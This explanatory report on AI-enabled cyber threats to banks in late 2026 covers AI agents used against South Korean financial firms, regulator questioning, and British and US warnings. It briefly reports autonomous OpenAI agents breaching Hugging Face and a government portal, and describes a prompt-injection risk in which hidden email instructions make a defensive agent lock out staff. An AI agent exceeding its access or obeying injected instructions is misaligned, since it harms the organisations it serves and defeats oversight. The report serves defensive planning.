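This head start helps only those who can fix flaws quickly. Mozilla could, because it owns Firefox and employs the people who fix it. After almost five months, most of the lead the institute had estimated, the volunteers who maintain open-source software had fixed very few of the flaws Mythos found. Banks of every size run some of that software.

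Attackers need only one flaw they can exploit, and AI has made attempts cheap. Crisanto and colleagues cite an estimate that a complete attack costs $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, but possibly only $50 to $100 with the Chinese model DeepSeek, which would make even a four-branch bank worth attacking.

Less skilled criminals can also attempt more. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It classed 33% of the users as medium or high risk in the first six months and 56% in the next six. In one campaign that began in December 2025, a single attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies and stole data on up to 195 million people, using Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. But Gambit Security, the security company that investigated, concluded that standard measures such as patching could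 have dealt with many of the weaknesses.

For now, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders at any organisation that patches slowly, whatever its size. The largest banks have the best chance of reversing this. They own much of their code, can pay people to fix it and have had access to the strongest models since the spring. But they also have far more software for attackers to search, much of it old.

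A community bank has fewer systems to defend than a large bank, but it also has less control over them. If its core processor hosts those systems, scans them with a good AI model and installs patches within days, the bank could become safer with almost no effort. Another bank with the same processor might run its own copy of the software and install patches once a quarter. The processor's improved scanning could put that bank in more danger for a while, because attackers can study each new patch to find the flaw it fixes months before the bank installs it.

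## October to December 2026: attacks, closer questioning and a challenge from the Senate

### The hack of South Korean banks

An unknown attacker was using AI agents to break into South Korean financial firms in the week that Bowman's video played in Denver. The campaign ran from late September to early October 2026. Much of the public evidence about the attacker comes from *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), which the security company CrowdStrike published on 7 October.

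CrowdStrike's researchers traced the attacks to a single internet address. The attacker had left folders on the servers open to anyone. The folders contained records of the attacker's sessions with AI tools, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026).

The main tool was ARTEX, a free AI agent for penetration testing that a Chinese security engineer had published earlier in the year. Anyone can download it, but it has no language model of its own, so the user connects it to one. Its web page has a warning against running it on real online systems, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

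The attacker mostly ran ARTEX on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model, but also used Claude Code and asked Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data. It is less clear how much of the hacking a Claude model did, because Claude Code can run on other companies' models. In some sessions the attacker ran Claude Code with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026).

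Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike considered the attacker fairly unskilled. When a reporter asked what the AI had made possible, he replied "All of it", according to Moon (2026) in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*. The AI tools searched websites for flaws and carried out SQL injection, an old technique for extracting information from a website's database.

Suppose the four-branch bank's statement page takes the account number from a customer's request and pastes it into a database command. An attacker can send a fragment of database code instead of a number. If the site doesn't check what it receives, the database treats the fragment as part of the command and may return every customer's record. Finding such a page and writing the right fragment used to require training.

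Yegaram Savings Bank reported a breach affecting 40,000 people, and Shinhan Bank reported one affecting about 25,000. The Shinhan data included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers, and Hana Bank reported 89.

*AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports that South Korea's Financial Services Commission had counted 16 attacked firms and about 100,000 exposed records by 14 October. Some records contained resident registration numbers, which identify Koreans throughout their lives. The commission had found no evidence that account or card numbers had leaked, but it warned customers about phishing and loan scams, because a criminal who knows someone's income and loan limit can make a convincing false offer.

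The 16 firms affected were both large and small, and included some of the country's largest banks, four savings banks and the federation of community credit cooperatives.

### Who did it

CrowdStrike has "moderate confidence" that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. It bases this on the use of ARTEX and on prompts written in Chinese. The prompts are better evidence, because people outside China can also download ARTEX. The search for buyers supports the financial motive.

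The evidence pointing to a particular person is weaker. In one session, the user asked for a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong, a province in southern China, after first entering a birth date that would make the person 19. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike thinks the details probably belong to the attacker but cannot confirm the link. The identity could also be invented.

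A man who answered a call to a phone number in CrowdStrike's report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter. China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the case and that China opposes hacking.

South Korean police were still considering whether the attacker was an individual or an organised group. They had identified 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks, and the attacker had used most of them to hide. The Financial Services Commission was investigating whether the same group had attacked all 16 firms. The evidence that AI was used is therefore strong for the intrusions that CrowdStrike traced, but weaker for the others that the commission counted.

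The police may never identify the attacker. A South Korean lawmaker said 16 of 18 suspected overseas attacks on the country's financial firms since 2024 remained unsolved, according to The Korea Herald's *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026).

### Whether Bowman's four defences would have helped

The attacker got in through the banks' secondary systems. At one bank it was a service that lets loan brokers check the progress of applications, and at another it was a mobile system that supports employees' work. Meyers said banks that had tested only their core systems had left the others exposed.

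An inventory would have helped by showing which systems outsiders could reach. The banks presumably knew the broker service existed, but a list with the date of each system's last test would have made a missing test obvious.

Access controls could have limited the damage. In an SQL injection, the attacker can usually read whatever the website has permission to read. A service that only reports whether a loan is approved doesn't need to read customers' incomes. If the bank had given it access only to the status of loan applications, the same attack would have exposed much less data.

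Patching would have helped if the flaw was in a supplier's product and the supplier had already fixed it. If a bank or its contractor had written the faulty code, there would have been no patch until somebody found the flaw. It is not clear which kind of flaw the attacker used at each bank. Bowman also recommended a sound process for finding vulnerabilities, which in this case would mean testing the broker service as carefully as online banking.

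Phishing-resistant logins would probably have helped least, because SQL injection can bypass the login page. They are more useful afterwards, when criminals may use the stolen details to write believable messages to customers and employees.

The Financial Services Commission had inspected 555 firms by 8 October and found deficiencies at 130 of them (23.4%). Common problems included basic lapses such as missing patches, poor oversight of systems that their makers no longer support, and weak login and permission checks on external systems. Bowman's advice covers most of these. Firms also commonly lacked 24-hour monitoring, which is much harder for a bank with two technicians to fix.

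Park does not report how many of the 16 victims were among the 130 firms, so the inspections are better evidence that basic gaps were common than that those gaps caused the breaches. Meyers does make that connection, saying the attack succeeded because the systems had no security and "poor hygiene". His view deserves some weight because CrowdStrike, which sells AI security tools, would have gained more from blaming a lack of AI.

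South Korean officials wanted better basic security and more use of AI. Lee Eog-weon, the commission's chairman, admitted that its response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas" and said defenders had no choice but to use AI. The commission was considering loosening the "network separation" rules, which keep financial firms' internal systems apart from the internet, so that firms could use outside AI services to look for flaws.

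The case also suggests that advice alone is not always enough. The commission had repeatedly told firms to inspect their systems after earlier incidents, including a large breach at Lotte Card in 2025, but nearly a quarter of the firms it inspected still had deficiencies. It now plans to make chief executives and boards more accountable. A parliamentary committee summoned the heads of the five major commercial banks to a hearing on 19 October. In Denver, Bowman had asked boards to take an active part but set no new penalty for those that did not.

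### New questions for banks in October

Anand and colleagues reported on 13 October that the Federal Reserve and two other top US regulators were questioning banks about their use of advanced AI models. Three unnamed people described the questions, which added to those examiners had been asking since June. The regulators asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

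A bank's employees can send information to an AI service that a Chinese company runs, or the bank can download a Chinese model and run it on its own computers. Downloading the model keeps the information inside the bank, but the bank still has to trust a model whose training it cannot inspect. A community bank may not know that a supplier's chatbot runs on a Chinese model. To answer the regulators, it would have to extend its inventory to the AI inside the products it buys.

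This question is about the banks' own technology. A bank that avoids Chinese models is no better protected against a criminal who uses DeepSeek.

The question about cyber defence is more relevant to Bowman's advice. An AI agent that can cut off an intruder at night needs permission to disconnect computers or lock accounts. An attacker could hide instructions in an email the agent reads that make it lock out the bank's own staff. The bank should therefore apply least privilege to the agent, as it would to an employee. For example, it might let the agent disconnect one teller's computer on its own but require a person's approval to shut down online banking.

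Recent incidents had made the third question more pressing. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. In September, Australia said an autonomous OpenAI agent had also breached a government health statistics portal in June, according to Claims Journal. A bank that has a "kill switch" for its agents should test it before an emergency.

These questions were not requirements, and they went beyond the federal guidance on model risk, which still excluded AI agents. Anand and colleagues also reported that advances in AI might lead to more formal guidance in some jurisdictions.

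European supervisors were more concerned with recovery. Three people told Reuters that the Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, because AI might seriously disrupt financial markets sooner than they had feared. The ECB was already waiting for the action plans due on 31 October. One unnamed senior executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banking and markets within six months. A bank would need most of that time to test its backups and fix any problems the tests revealed.

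The four defences Bao lists from Bowman's speech are mostly meant to keep attackers out or confine them. The European supervisors were asking what happens when that fails. A community bank could ask its core processor the same question, particularly how long the processor would need to restore every client bank at once.

### Warren's challenge to the limits on criticism

On 23 October, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged the federal banking regulators to scrap their recent limits on supervisory criticism. She warned that the limits could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360. The OCC and FDIC's version was due to take effect ten days later.

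Her argument depends on timing. If attackers can exploit a flaw within days, an examiner has to get a bank to fix weak security before anything goes wrong. The new threshold makes this harder because, unless the bank has violated the law, the examiner must show actual or reasonably expected financial harm.

The South Korean breaches illustrate the problem, because leaks of names and incomes harm customers before they harm the bank. After those attacks, an American examiner who found an untested broker service could more easily argue that the bank itself would suffer.

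Warren had opposed the policies before Mythos existed. In February, she and four Democratic colleagues asked the OCC and the FDIC to withdraw their proposal, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Reed, Van Hollen, Whitehouse, Blumenthal Call On OCC and FDIC* (2026). They argued that weaker supervision would encourage risk-taking and leave consumers more exposed to bank failures. The agencies adopted the final text in August.

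In June she added AI to her argument in a letter to Treasury Secretary Bessent, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. She wrote that models such as Mythos could "supercharge" attackers. She said the Treasury's deregulation and cuts to the number of bank examiners had made the financial system more vulnerable.

The staff cuts and the higher threshold are separate complaints, but each makes the other worse. Bowman announced in October 2025 that the Federal Reserve's supervision division would lose 30% of its staff. With fewer examiners, supervisors have less time to gather the evidence the threshold requires. The Wall Street Journal reported in January that current and former staff were worried about Bowman's leadership, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Democrats demand Fed release info on bank supervision changes* (2026). A letter from Democratic senators to Bowman, also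 published by the Senate Banking Committee, quotes a report that examiners took her policies to mean they should avoid being tough on banks.

Bowman said the staff cut would create "a flatter organizational structure and fewer management layers", Banking Dive reported. If most of the lost jobs are in management, examinations may suffer less than one would expect from a 30% cut. She defends the threshold by arguing that supervisors should concentrate on the problems that can make a bank fail.

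In September, Bowman said the early findings of a review she had commissioned of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 failure supported her call for new reporting practices among supervisors (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*). That bank failed after losses on its investments and a run by depositors. The case may be a good argument for watching financial risks closely, but it provides little evidence on how examiners should treat an unpatched website.

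Warren is right that a test based on financial harm fits cybersecurity badly, but repealing the policies would also bring back criticisms of minor paperwork. The agencies could address much of her objection by telling examiners that long delays in patching internet-facing systems normally count as a reasonable expectation of harm. They could probably do this without new rulemaking, which the OCC and the FDIC would need for a repeal.

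### Bowman's remarks in November

On 8 November, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Board Gov. Michelle Bowman Flags Bank Cyber Risks* reported further remarks by Bowman on the subject. She called cybersecurity a major concern for banks and mentioned its role in defending against AI attacks and fraud. She also urged law enforcement and government agencies to coordinate to close the routes criminals use for fraud.

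The emphasis on coordination was more noticeable than in accounts of her Denver speech. Coordination makes sense for fraud because one bank may see only one false loan application, while the police or another agency can connect it to fifty others. But it does little about an unpatched server, which the bank or its supplier still has to fix. EconoTimes' short report mentions no new guidance or deadline.

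### The British and American warnings

Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned on 3 November of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. The danger was that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale, though he did not think AI had invented new kinds of attack, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Martin noted that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws software makers were finding.

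Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors were reporting that attackers had misused AI tools designed for security testing. ARTEX was the main tool, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers combined these tools with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers.

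The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses, and said the tools gave attackers no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. It said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The speed, cost and persistence of the attacks had changed. A bank that leaves a server unpatched for a month has always taken a risk, but more attackers may now try that server in that time.

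This strongly supports Bowman's advice, because the NCSC sees incidents across a whole country and has no security software to sell. Its evidence is biased towards clumsy attacks, though, which victims notice more often than skilful ones. "Nearly all" therefore applies only to the attacks that were discovered, and may leave out some of the most capable attackers.

The NCSC asked for more a week later, after GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026), published on 1 December, warned that progress in frontier AI had changed the risk for all organisations. The NCSC wanted them to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

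The two British statements are compatible, since the first was about attacks that criminals had carried out with cheap tools and the second was about what the best models could do with their safeguards switched off. The AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in July. If that gap holds, criminals could have models comparable to GPT-6 Astra during the first half of 2027.

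In Denver, Bowman recommended patching but did not say within how many days, and many organisations take weeks. The four-branch bank could get closer to the NCSC's standard by turning on automatic updates for its browsers and laptops, where a bad update would cause limited trouble. It cannot update software that its core processor has yet to fix. Reducing exposure is often easier. For example, if only two employees use a remote login page, the technician can block everyone else's access to it in an afternoon.

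The FBI also warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The US government counts financial services among those sectors. The warning roughly matches the British timing, so a community banker has less reason to regard the South Korean attacks as a distant problem. It strengthens the case for acting soon on Bowman's recommendations, though it covers so many sectors that a small bank can learn little from it about its own chances of being attacked.

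### Weaknesses in encryption

Also on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) named no algorithms and withheld the methods used to find the weaknesses. The companies said these posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US government chose for their resistance to future quantum computers.

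Britain's cyber agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard common in online finance, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

Banks use cryptography to keep information secret and to prove where it came from. If an encryption algorithm fails, a thief who recorded encrypted traffic years ago could read it. If a signature algorithm fails, an attacker could forge a payment instruction or a software update. Even passkeys rely on signature algorithms, because the device signs each login with its private key. That is not a reason to go back to texted codes, which thieves can already steal without breaking any cryptography.

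A bank needs to know where it uses a weak algorithm before it can replace it. It can begin by recording in its inventory the encryption its systems use, including websites, remote connections, cash machines, backups and links to payment networks. Old equipment deserves the most attention because its maker may never update it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own move to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027.

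A community bank will depend on its suppliers for most of this work. It does not need to shut anything down, but it should ask its core processor which algorithms protect its accounts and payments, and when the processor expects to replace the old ones.
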